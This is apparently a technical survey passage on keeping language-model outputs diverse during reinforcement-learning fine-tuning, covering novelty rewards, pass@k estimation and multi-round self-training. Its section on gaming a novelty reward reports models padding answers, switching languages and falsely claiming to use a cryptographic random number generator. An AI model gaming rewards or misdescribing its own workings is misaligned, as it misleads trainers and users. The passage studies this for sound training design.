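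*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several other signals of novelty that researchers have tried. Some compare embeddings of the responses or the model's hidden states. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and a large prediction error suggests that a response is unfamiliar. None of these signals directly identifies the approach a response takes to the problem.

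*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two responses that use the quadratic formula can look different if one shows every step and the other is simplified at once. Factoring the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different approach.

### Using a model to recognize rare approaches

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent. Their method, DARLING, multiplies the reward for correctness by the share of other responses in the group that differ from the one being scored:

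r_i = R_i × (number of different responses) / (G − 1)

Because DARLING multiplies the two factors, a wrong response to a mathematics problem gets a reward of zero, no matter how unusual it is. DARLING then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label whether pairs of solutions used the same strategy, then trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier on those labels. The classifier agreed with the larger model on 89% of 200 held-out examples. At that rate, the two would disagree on about three of the 28 pairs in a group of eight responses. Li and colleagues didn't check the mathematics labels against human judgments. A separate classifier for ordinary chat responses agreed with human annotators 78% of the time.

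Hu and colleagues instead give a language model all the responses to a problem at once and ask it to group them by approach. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for a policy with 7 billion. They then divide each GRPO advantage by a power of the group's size:

A_i / f_i^α

Here f_i is the number of responses that use the same approach as response i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

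The two methods also use different criteria for whether solutions are distinct. Hu and colleagues tell the judge to ignore differences in sub-steps. Under DARLING's labelling prompt, solutions that share a general approach still count as different if important intermediate steps differ.

The next table compares three of these methods with GRPO on an invented group of eight responses to the handshake problem. Five correctly halve the product, one halves it but makes an arithmetic error, one uses the running sum correctly, and one tries an unrelated method and fails. For the unlikeliness reward, the five correct responses that halve the product are the most likely, and the running-sum response is the least likely. DARLING's advantages are on a smaller scale, so advantages are best compared within each column.

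| Response | GRPO | Unlikeliness reward | DARLING | Hu and colleagues, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved product, correct (five) | +0.58 | +0.33 to +0.67 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Running sum, correct | +0.58 | +0.92 | +0.70 | +0.58 |
| Halved product, wrong | −1.73 | −1.71 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated method, wrong | −1.73 | −1.71 | −0.30 | −1.73 |

All three methods favour the running sum, but DARLING also slightly discourages the five common correct responses, because each earns less than the group's average. Hu and colleagues' method penalizes failed attempts at something new especially heavily, giving the failed unrelated method six times the penalty of the slip in the common one. Applying the weights only to correct responses would avoid this.

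Both methods also count wrong responses when they measure rarity. Suppose eight attempts at a hard problem all use the same approach and only one succeeds. DARLING gives the successful response a reward of zero, so the group produces no update. Hu and colleagues' method still reinforces that response, but with α = 1 the response's advantage is an eighth of what GRPO would give. Comparing correct responses only with each other would preserve the learning signal on such problems.

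### Results with judged diversity

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four competition benchmarks. The table shows average scores. For the third row, they replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 23.4% | 53.4% |
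| Correctness × new word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × judged difference (DARLING) | 26.9% | 61.0% |

DARLING improved both measures, while rewarding new word sequences slightly lowered pass@1. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO left its scores about the same, so that change doesn't explain DARLING's gain. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised average pass@128 from 60.0% to 70.2%. The paper's full results show pass@1 rising from 32.2% to 36.1%, but its summary reports a gain of only 1.9 points. Three of the four benchmarks have just 30 problems each.

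Li and colleagues compared DARLING with the unlikeliness reward only on open-ended prompts, where a second model scored the quality of the responses. They counted how many distinct responses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the same prompt. The average was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after GRPO, 3.53 with the unlikeliness reward and 5.49 with DARLING. This suggests that a trained classifier identifies real differences between responses better than low probability does, at least in conversation and creative writing. The comparison slightly favours DARLING, because its training classifier and the one used for testing learned from the same human annotations.

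Hu and colleagues tested their method in mathematics, physics and medicine, with eight responses per problem in training. They report the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k over every k up to a limit. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with a limit of 256:

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Rare approaches rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 33.5% |
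| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 32.2% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| MedCaseReasoning | 68.2% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

The method beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it only matched the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B and a limit of 64, it also beat *DAPO* by 1.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 0.4 on physics, which is about one problem out of 236.

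Hu and colleagues also checked directly whether the trained model used more approaches. For 20 difficult AIME problems, they collected human solutions, grouped those with the same central idea into one approach, and counted how many of these approaches appeared among the model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more approaches than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human approaches, while the untrained model found two. This is better evidence of variety in approach than entropy or pass@k. But the comparison didn't include a GRPO-trained model, so some of the difference could come from reinforcement learning in general.

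### Gaming a novelty reward

A policy can earn a novelty reward without finding a new approach. When Li and colleagues rewarded new word sequences, the model often switched languages or added comments about how hard the problem was. In one response, the model gave the final answer, then discussed what it had learned, suggested similar problems and rated the question's difficulty. None of this changed the verifier's verdict, but it made the response look different from the others.

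A trained classifier is harder to fool this way, but DARLING's published examples show a similar problem. Asked four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 53 every time. After training with DARLING, it answered 53 twice, 73 once and 67 once, with a different explanation each time. Three of those four explanations said the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, which the model had no means of using. Li and colleagues present the varied explanations as a form of diversity, but a trainer who wants different answers would probably see them as padding.

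Like selecting for diversity, using a judge can give extra weight to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the judge may correctly decide that no other response contains the same mistake. A verifier that checks every step, as Lean does, would reject these solutions.

Two simple precautions are to strip everything after the final answer before judging novelty and to limit the extra reward a rare response can earn. It also helps to have a person read a sample of the highest-reward responses during training, since a rising diversity score could come from new approaches or from new padding. Using a judge also adds computation. Hu and colleagues' judge is several times larger than the policy and reads every response in full. Li and colleagues chose a small classifier because they considered language-model judges too computationally demanding to run during training.

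### Bonuses for rarely seen final answers

Final answers are much easier to compare than approaches. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even with a large number of samples, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. They also found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on problems the model hadn't yet solved. GRPO gives no direct update on those problems, so the loss of diversity must have carried over from problems the model had solved.

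Their simplest method adds a bonus to the advantage of each response, proportional to

b = min(1, 1/√N)

where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to that problem during training. An answer gets a bonus of 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. A policy could exploit this by reasoning as usual and then writing a random number at the end. To prevent that, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

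Song and colleagues tested the bonus on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 7,500 MATH problems and on Qwen2.5-7B with 3,840 harder ones, repeating each experiment three times. The bonus helped the models solve more training problems, but it didn't reliably improve test results. They suspect that it rewarded the models too much for returning to wrong answers. This kind of bonus comes from problems with uncertain rewards, where trying an option again provides more information. A verifier gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so repeating a wrong answer provides no new information, yet the second attempt still earns 71% of the original bonus.

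Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus the first three times it appears, no bonus the fourth time and a penalty after that. The correct answer to an easy problem also appears often, and penalizing it would discourage the model from solving the problem, so Song and colleagues turn the bonus off when every response in a group is correct. This version improved test results over GRPO for both models and gave the best pass@k at most values of k.

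Another version ignores the history and penalizes each response according to how many others in the same group give the same answer. It solved fewer training problems than the version with a constant, but gave better pass@k at large k by the end of training. Its effect on groups of eight responses from the Qwen model shows where the additional variety appeared:

| Method | Different answers, solved problems | Different answers, unsolved problems | Entropy, correct responses | Entropy, wrong responses |
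|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| History bonus minus a constant | 2.27 | 4.86 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 2.28 | 5.39 | 0.086 | 0.153 |

Almost all the added variety was in wrong responses and unsolved problems. This variety can be useful, because a policy that keeps giving the same wrong answer needs to try something else. But much of it may be noise, since an arithmetic slip produces a new answer as easily as a new approach does.

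A bonus for new answers also can't preserve a rare method that leads to a familiar answer. For ten people, halving 10 × 9 and adding 9 + 8 + ... + 1 both give 45 handshakes, so the two methods earn the same bonus even if the policy rarely uses one of them.

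## Measuring whether diversity survives a round

Pass@1 can rise after a round whether the model's range of solutions grew or shrank. A trainer can check the range with pass@k at many values of k and with counts of different solutions, though either measure can miss a real loss of diversity or show one that didn't happen.

### Estimating pass@k without bias

For each problem, the evaluator draws n responses, counts the c correct ones and computes

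pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of sets of k responses that contain no correct one. If 3 of 64 responses are correct, a random set of eight contains none of them with probability (56 × 55 × 54) / (64 × 63 × 62), or 0.665, so pass@8 is 0.335.

Inserting the observed success rate, 3/64, into 1 − (1−p)^k gives only 0.319. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, even when the number of responses, n, is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve just because the evaluator drew more responses.

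*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the unbiased formula requires independent responses and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. Solutions written from one shared list of plans are not independent. When k equals n, every problem scores either 0 or 1, so the estimate is noisiest at the right-hand end of the curve, where the trainer looks for lost diversity.

### The crossover test

The crossover test plots pass@k for the base model and the trained model on the same problems. If the trained model leads at small k and the base model overtakes it at large k, researchers usually interpret this as sharpening, meaning that some of the base model's solutions have become too rare to find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this comparison to many models, and researchers still dispute its conclusion that RLVR adds no new reasoning paths.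 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also describes the opposite result, where the trained model's range has grown because it solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of samples.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short programs that transform text, then trained for two rounds on the ones that worked. On the easier set of test problems, the share solved within 8 attempts (pass@8) rose from 46.0% to 53.0%, but the share solved within 64 attempts fell from 68.0% to 61.5%.

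A model trained with reinforcement learning can also start behind its base model and overtake it as the number of attempts grows. On one category of tool-use tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model led by 4 points at 64 attempts.

A related check covers only the problems a model has apparently learned to solve. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, collected the problems that a later round's model solved in a single attempt and the first-round model did not. They gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each, and it solved nearly all of them. This suggests that later rounds mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The check can't detect problems that the later model can no longer solve, so the trainer should also run it in reverse.

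### False and hidden crossings

The difference between two pass@k curves is often only a point or two at large k, so a visible crossing may be noise. Separate error bars at each k can't rule this out, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses and their errors tend to be correlated. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, computes one confidence band for the whole difference curve, based on how much the difference varies between problems. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

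Yang tested nine public RLVR models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other models may still have lost something. For one of them, simulations put the chance of confirming a real crossing at just 14%, even with 256 responses to each of 1,000 problems.

The token limit matters too, because a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer responses than their trained versions, so a tight limit lowers their scores more. The table shows the effect for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with RLVR. Each difference is the trained model's score minus the base model's, in points. The largest k was 64, except at 16,000 tokens, where it was 256.

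| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 | Visible, but not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 | Confirmed |

Here the short limit hid a loss and more than doubled the apparent gain in pass@1. A short limit can also cause a loss. On coding problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and a second trained model, ProRL, ran out of tokens more often than their base model and scored below it at every k. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, neither had a confirmed loss.

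Half the problems used for the table came from DeepScaleR's training data, so Yang repeated the test at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems outside that data. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters had confirmed crossings, and two with 7 billion had no confirmed loss.

Several other limits apply even with enough tokens and problems:

- **Guessable answers.** Answers on the AIME exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, raised the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312 and saw correct answers to new problems. When GPT-5 checked the reasoning, none of these solutions held up. Deng and colleagues inspected a random sample by hand and found that most correct answers had valid reasoning, but such a sample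 probably contains few answers to the hardest problems, where guesses matter most. Guessing can favour a base model at large k if its answers are more scattered, and so look like sharpening in the trained model.
- **Finite k.** Pass@64 is only a lower bound on what a model can solve with more attempts. In Yang's own GRPO runs, the trained models fell behind at about k = 200, which a test with 128 responses would have missed.
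- **Temperature.** With 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6, Qwen3-4B solved 18 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. Adding the same number at other temperatures up to 1.2 raised this to 22. The choice can change the verdict on training, as Wu and colleagues found with the Polaris model. It stayed ahead of its base model through 128 attempts at a single temperature, but when they pooled the base model's responses across temperatures, each model left three problems unsolved.
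- **False zeros.** A model that solves a problem 4.6% of the time still fails all 64 attempts about once in 20 tries. Its true pass@8 is 31%, but the estimate is zero at every k. Small categories have the same problem. In Strozzi's experiments, some kinds of task had a success rate of zero when the test set contained only three to five of them, but 5% to 38% in larger samples. A rise from zero in such a category is not evidence of a new ability.

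### What each diversity measure counts

Because pass@k can stay the same while a model loses approaches, the trainer also has to compare the solutions themselves.

| Measure | What it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over the next token | Choices between synonyms raise it |
| Distinct n-grams | Different sequences of n words | Paraphrases look like variety |
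| Embedding similarity | How close solutions are as vectors (lower means more varied) | Mixes method with wording and layout |
| Distinct equations | Different equations in a set of solutions | Reordered terms can count as new, and methods explained in words don't count |
| Distinct working programs | Different programs that pass the checks | Trivial rewrites count as new |
| Judged approaches | Groups of solutions that use the same method | The judge makes mistakes and adds computation |

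Measures that don't need a judge can give quick warnings, but they often give conflicting results. Deng and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to cover 95% of the model's probability at each step. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised this number but reduced the variety of final answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a sharper disagreement between diversity measures in story writing. After full post-training of a reasoning model, the stories used more varied language but were more alike in content. A score based on distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

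Diversity across all responses falls when a model makes fewer kinds of mistake, so *Progress or Regress?* reports distinct n-grams, embedding distance and distinct equations separately for correct and incorrect responses. With Mistral-7B and 50 responses per problem, all three measures fell over the rounds in both groups.

Finally, examining the solutions collected for training is a poor substitute for testing the trained model. In Strozzi's runs, the number of distinct working programs per solved training task rose while coverage at 64 attempts fell.

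### Richness and evenness

Even with a perfect judge of approaches, two reasonable measures of diversity can rank models in opposite order. Richness is the number of approaches a model uses, and evenness is how equally it uses them. If model A uses one approach in 70% of its correct solutions and six others in 5% each, while model B uses three approaches equally often, A ranks higher on richness and B ranks higher on evenness.

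| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approaches | 7 | 3 |
| Chance that two solutions share an approach | 51% | 33% |
| Average number of approaches in 4 solutions | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Average number of approaches in 64 solutions | 6.8 | 3.0 |

Model A is richer, with four more approaches that a later round could reinforce, but model B is more even, so it provides more variety in a small group. The last two rows also show that a count of approaches means little without the number of solutions it is based on.

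Rényi entropy covers both properties with one adjustable number, α. If p_i is the share of kind i, then

H_α = log₂(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, the Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the number of kinds. At α = 2, it is the collision entropy, which is higher when two random draws are less likely to match. As α grows, the entropy depends more on the most common kinds. The Vendi score uses the limit at α = 1, which is Shannon entropy. If different approaches had nothing in common, the two models would score almost the same, with 3.2 effective approaches for A and 3.0 for B.

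In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) measured these entropies for the words in text from GPT-2, a small, older language model, after nine rounds of training on its own output without a verifier. At T = 1, the number of distinct words in a 13,000-word sample fell by 24%, but collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits, so two randomly chosen words were about half as likely to match. The model had lost rare words but also used its most common ones less. In samples of up to 1,000 words, it used more distinct words than before this training.

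The temperature used to generate the training text determined which measures rose. At temperatures between about 0.93 and 1.03, richness fell while the entropy that depends only on the most common word rose. A trainer who tracked only one measure could therefore conclude that a temperature preserved diversity even though another had fallen.

More evenness didn't mean better text either. At T = 1, the model's perplexity on human writing became 3.8 times worse. Srivastava recommends reporting entropies at several values of α, together with the sample size and a separate measure of quality. These experiments counted words, so they don't show what happens to the diversity of approaches under RFT or RLVR. With a verifier, the trainer can control for quality by measuring diversity only among correct solutions.

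### Where post-training loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues used embedding distance to find which stage of post-training reduces the diversity of a model's outputs most. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks ranging from summarization to code. Olmo 3 is an open 7-billion-parameter model, and its developers released a version after every stage. The developers trained the Think version on reasoning generated by two other models. For the Instruct version, they started from Think's fine-tuned model and trained it on more varied sources. For RL-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

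| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the diversity loss in both versions that used it, so a trainer who starts measuring at the reinforcement-learning stage may have a model that has already lost diversity. But RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because it learned less. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

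On GSM8K, a task with a verifier, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version, compared with an average of 5% across tasks.

Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, between 57% and 64% of the drop remained on mathematics, 38% on the MBPP coding exercises and less than 10% on HumanEval. Someone who looked only at the total drop would overestimate the harm on code.

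The remaining variety among correct responses appears to be useful. Two of the models each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt, but one had twice as much diversity among its correct responses. Taking the majority answer from 16 responses raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

These results cover only final responses, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity. A model could try several approaches in its reasoning and still write similar final solutions.

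### A minimal report for a round

A trainer can make rounds comparable by recording the same few things each time:

- **Fixed problems.** Every round should use the same held-out problems, and adding problems usually helps more than adding responses. In one of Yang's simulations, with about a million responses in total, the chance of detecting a loss at large k was 88% with 4,000 problems and 49% with 1,000.
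- **Fixed budget.** The number of responses, token limit and temperature should stay the same, and the report should include the share of responses cut off. Diversity measures should use the same number of correct responses per problem for each model.
- **Several seeds.** Repeating the evaluation measures only the noise in testing, so the training itself also needs repeating. In one of Strozzi's training runs, the second round seemed to help more than the first on harder problems (3.9 points against 3.2). Across four runs, the average gain fell from 5.1 points to 2.8.
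- **The whole pass@k curve.** The report should show the base model, the previous round and the new one at every k up to the number of responses, with a confidence band for the differences. It should also keep the number of correct responses to each problem, since an average can hide opposite changes. In Yang's tests, the base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

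## Whether diversity schemes add useful rounds of fine-tuning

A diversity scheme adds useful rounds if, in the same training loop, the model keeps improving for more rounds with the scheme than without it. A higher score alone doesn't show this. The table gives invented pass@1 scores on held-out problems, with round 0 as the starting model.

| Loop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
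| Plain | 40% | 46% | 49% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With scheme A | 40% | 49% | 52% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| With scheme B | 40% | 45% | 49% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Scheme A produces a better model than the plain loop, but both stop improving after round 3. Scheme B improves more slowly at first but gains another 3 points in rounds 4 and 5. A study that ended after round 2 would find no benefit from scheme B.

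A fair test has to meet four conditions:

- The researchers run the same loop with and without the scheme, using the same starting model, problems and training method.
- Both versions get the same sampling budget, and any extra models, judges or planning calls count towards it.
- The plain loop runs for enough rounds to level off.
- Several training runs with different random seeds give similar results. Late gains are often small, and near 60% accuracy a test of 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, even before any variation between training runs.

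None of the studies below meets all four conditions. B-STaR's nine-round comparison with fixed settings comes close. Gurung and colleagues ran their planning prompts for only one round, so their results can't show whether diversity adds useful rounds.

### How far plain loops get

With ReST-EM, a form of RFT introduced in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), models kept improving over several rounds on MATH. On coding problems, however, most of the gain came from the first round, and further rounds lowered accuracy.

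Wu and colleagues, who named self-improvement reversal in July 2024, compared three kinds of loop on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One loop used RFT, one used direct preference optimization (DPO), and one alternated between the two. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same problem and makes the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. Round 1 was always ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions, and each later round sampled 50 responses per problem. The table shows pass@1 on GSM8K after round 1 and at the best later round.

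| Model | After round 1 | Best with RFT | Best with DPO | Best when alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

Accuracy generally levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B's solutions became less varied with all three methods, yet its accuracy peaked almost 4 points higher with the alternating method than with RFT alone. A plateau can therefore come from the training method, and changing the method can sometimes raise accuracy further without making solutions more varied.

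The reversal also affected performance on unfamiliar problems. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Further rounds of RFT or alternating training significantly lowered its accuracy on the algebra problems. DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity may be the bottleneck. They did not test a version of the loop that preserved diversity, so their evidence shows only that diversity and performance on unfamiliar problems declined together.

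### DIVE: more variety, same plateau

In January 2025, Qin and colleagues compared a plain training loop with DIVE. They trained Mistral-7B for six rounds of DPO, with an added loss term for imitating correct responses. In the plain loop, they sampled 10 or 50 responses per problem each round and built up to five preference pairs from them. DIVE adds the responses from all earlier rounds to this pool, then uses greedy selection to choose varied responses from it.

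The next table compares each version's best round out of six, with the plain loop before the arrow and DIVE after it. The last column is a score for distinct word sequences among correct responses.

| Problems and samples per round | Pass@1 | Pass@50 | Distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 | 70.4% → 70.7% | 97.6% → 97.5% | 0.345 → 0.397 |
| GSM8K, 50 | 71.8% → 72.2% | 97.5% → 97.2% | 0.309 → 0.448 |
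| MATH, 10 | 17.6% → 18.8% | 58.0% → 61.0% | 0.647 → 0.665 |
| MATH, 50 | 18.6% → 19.4% | 60.6% → 58.6% | 0.612 → 0.692 |

DIVE raised diversity by as much as 45%, but it raised pass@1 by about 1 point or less and improved pass@50 in only one of the four comparisons. Diversity fell steadily over the rounds in the plain loop, while with DIVE it held steady or rose. But accuracy typically peaked between rounds 4 and 6 in every version, so the extra diversity did not clearly make another round of fine-tuning useful.

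The clearest gain in accuracy came without an increase in diversity. With 10 samples per problem on MATH, adding old responses to the pool without selecting for diversity raised pass@1 from 17.6% to 19.4% and pass@50 from 58.0% to 61.0%, while the distinct-sequence score fell slightly, from 0.647 to 0.636. Old responses may help for reasons other than diversity, for example by supplying correct solutions to problems that the current model happens to miss.

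Reusing old responses also preserves variety with less sampling. Qin and colleagues compared it with drawing more new responses each round, with the pool growing from 10 to 60 responses per problem under both methods. Reuse needed 60 new responses per problem over the six rounds, compared with 210 for fresh sampling, and still produced more diverse models. This suggests that variety lost in early rounds is hard to recover by sampling more later.

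Correct responses from the plain loop also lost the most diversity on the easiest problems, where a second approach is least needed. The loss was 43.8% on those problems and 19.7% on the hardest.

DIVE meets the first three conditions reasonably well, although the number of training pairs varied between versions. Qin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a one-point difference could be chance. The result is evidence against a large benefit from this scheme on these problems. It doesn't rule out a benefit from schemes that protect solution approaches more directly, since greedy selection used word sequences and embeddings. The number of distinct equation sequences on GSM8K also rose, so the added variety was probably not only in wording.

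### Several specialized copies of one model

The strongest claim that diversity adds rounds comes from Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*. Their method trains several copies of the same model on different data, so that the copies grow apart:

1. Three copies, the generators, each answer a problem.
2. Three more copies, the critics, read a summary of the other answers and write revised ones.
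3. The majority among the final answers counts as correct, so the method needs no verifier.
4. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the majority. Each critic trains on its own exchanges that ended in the majority answer, including some that began with a wrong one.

The training set was 500 MATH problems from the three easiest levels, and the test set was 500 others. The table shows the accuracy of the whole group.

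| Model | Debate before training | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (4 billion parameters) | 53.4% | 58.8% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 22.5% | 28.2% |

When Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned specialized copies of a model, rounds 2 to 5 added 7.2 points of accuracy for Phi-3 and 5.7 for Mistral, an average of 1.8 and 1.4 points per round. When they trained a single model instead, accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell. The single model's responses became much more alike, while those of the specialized copies stayed as varied or became more so. Sampling from the single model at a temperature of 2 did not close the gap.

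This is the pattern of scheme B, but the two versions differ in more than diversity. The specialized version trains six models, half of them as critics that correct mistakes, while the single-model version trains one model on first answers. Subramaniam and colleagues removed the trained critics in a separate one-round test on MATH, and the specialized generators alone gave no advantage. Phi-3 scored 56.6% with specialized generators and 56.8% with a single trained model, Mistral scored 19.0% and 19.2%, and the single model led by more with Llama-3 and GPT-3.5. Specialized generators could still help in later rounds, but testing this would require running a version without critics for all five rounds.

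Majority voting can reward a widely shared mistake. When copies make different mistakes, the vote produces more accurate labels, so varied answers may have helped here by reducing errors in the training data. A loop with a reliable verifier doesn't have this problem and might gain less from the same scheme.

The budgets are also unequal, since Subramaniam and colleagues say their method takes substantially more computing resources to train and use. The error bars of about 2 points are what 500 test problems alone would give, so they don't include variation between training runs. The gains of 7.2 and 5.7 points are probably too large to be test noise, but the experiment doesn't show that diverse solutions caused them.

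### SOAR: gains continue while diversity falls

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, with accuracy rising for several rounds as solutions became more alike. Its method, SOAR, trains models to write Python programs for the ARC puzzles. In each round, the model writes up to 3,000 programs per puzzle and makes up to 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. Weighted voting among the programs' outputs then picks the answers. SOAR fine-tunes the original model on selected programs and repairs before the next round.

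SOAR also trains the model on failed programs. A program that gives the wrong outputs for its puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, the one defined by the outputs it does give. SOAR relabels the program as a solution to that puzzle, so even puzzles the model has never solved can supply training examples.

Pourcel and colleagues tested several ways to choose 50 programs per puzzle, using a single round with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

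| Programs chosen for training | Training puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.3% |
| Random choice, relabelled | 32.4% |
| Most accurate 50, relabelled | 34.3% |
| Correct only | 34.7% |
| Most accurate 25 and least accurate 25, relabelled | 36.5% |

The mixture of good and bad programs beat the most accurate 50 by about nine puzzles out of 400. The full method uses this mixture, so there is no multi-round run without it to compare against.

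After four rounds of SOAR, models with 7 to 123 billion parameters solved 19 to 27 percentage points more of the training puzzles, and the smallest model gained the most. Extra sampling can't explain this gain. Fine-tuning used only about 5% as much computation as a round of search, and the 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning still solved far fewer puzzles when it got 12,600 attempts at each, which matched the total computation of SOAR's first round. However, the model trained on correct programs for the same 400 puzzles, so part of the gain may come from making rare successes common enough to win the vote.

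Diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell steadily on puzzles the models solved. On unsolved puzzles it dropped after the first round and then levelled off, which Pourcel and colleagues attribute to relabelling. Gains shrank over the rounds, and the researchers name low diversity on unsolved puzzles as one likely bottleneck.

Their best evidence for that view comes from combining data from five models. Mistral-Large, the largest of the five, solved 28.5% of test puzzles after training on its own data and 40.1% after training on data from all five. The smallest model rose from 19.9% to 33.0%. Smaller models may have learned from stronger ones, but that can't fully explain the largest model's gain. The combined data also covered more rounds than each model's own data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

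Two more rounds of fine-tuning on the test puzzles, without their answers, then added another 3 to 5 points. Further rounds therefore still helped when the training data changed, even though the earlier gains had begun to slow.

### Restoring lost variety by averaging weights

Much of the loss of diversity can also occur within a single long round of fine-tuning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed TAMPO) fine-tuned small models for ten epochs on about 30,000 mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

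They explain this by how errors spread across problems. If e is the chance that one attempt at a problem fails, then for two attempts

average pass@2 = 1 − (mean of e)² − (variance of e)

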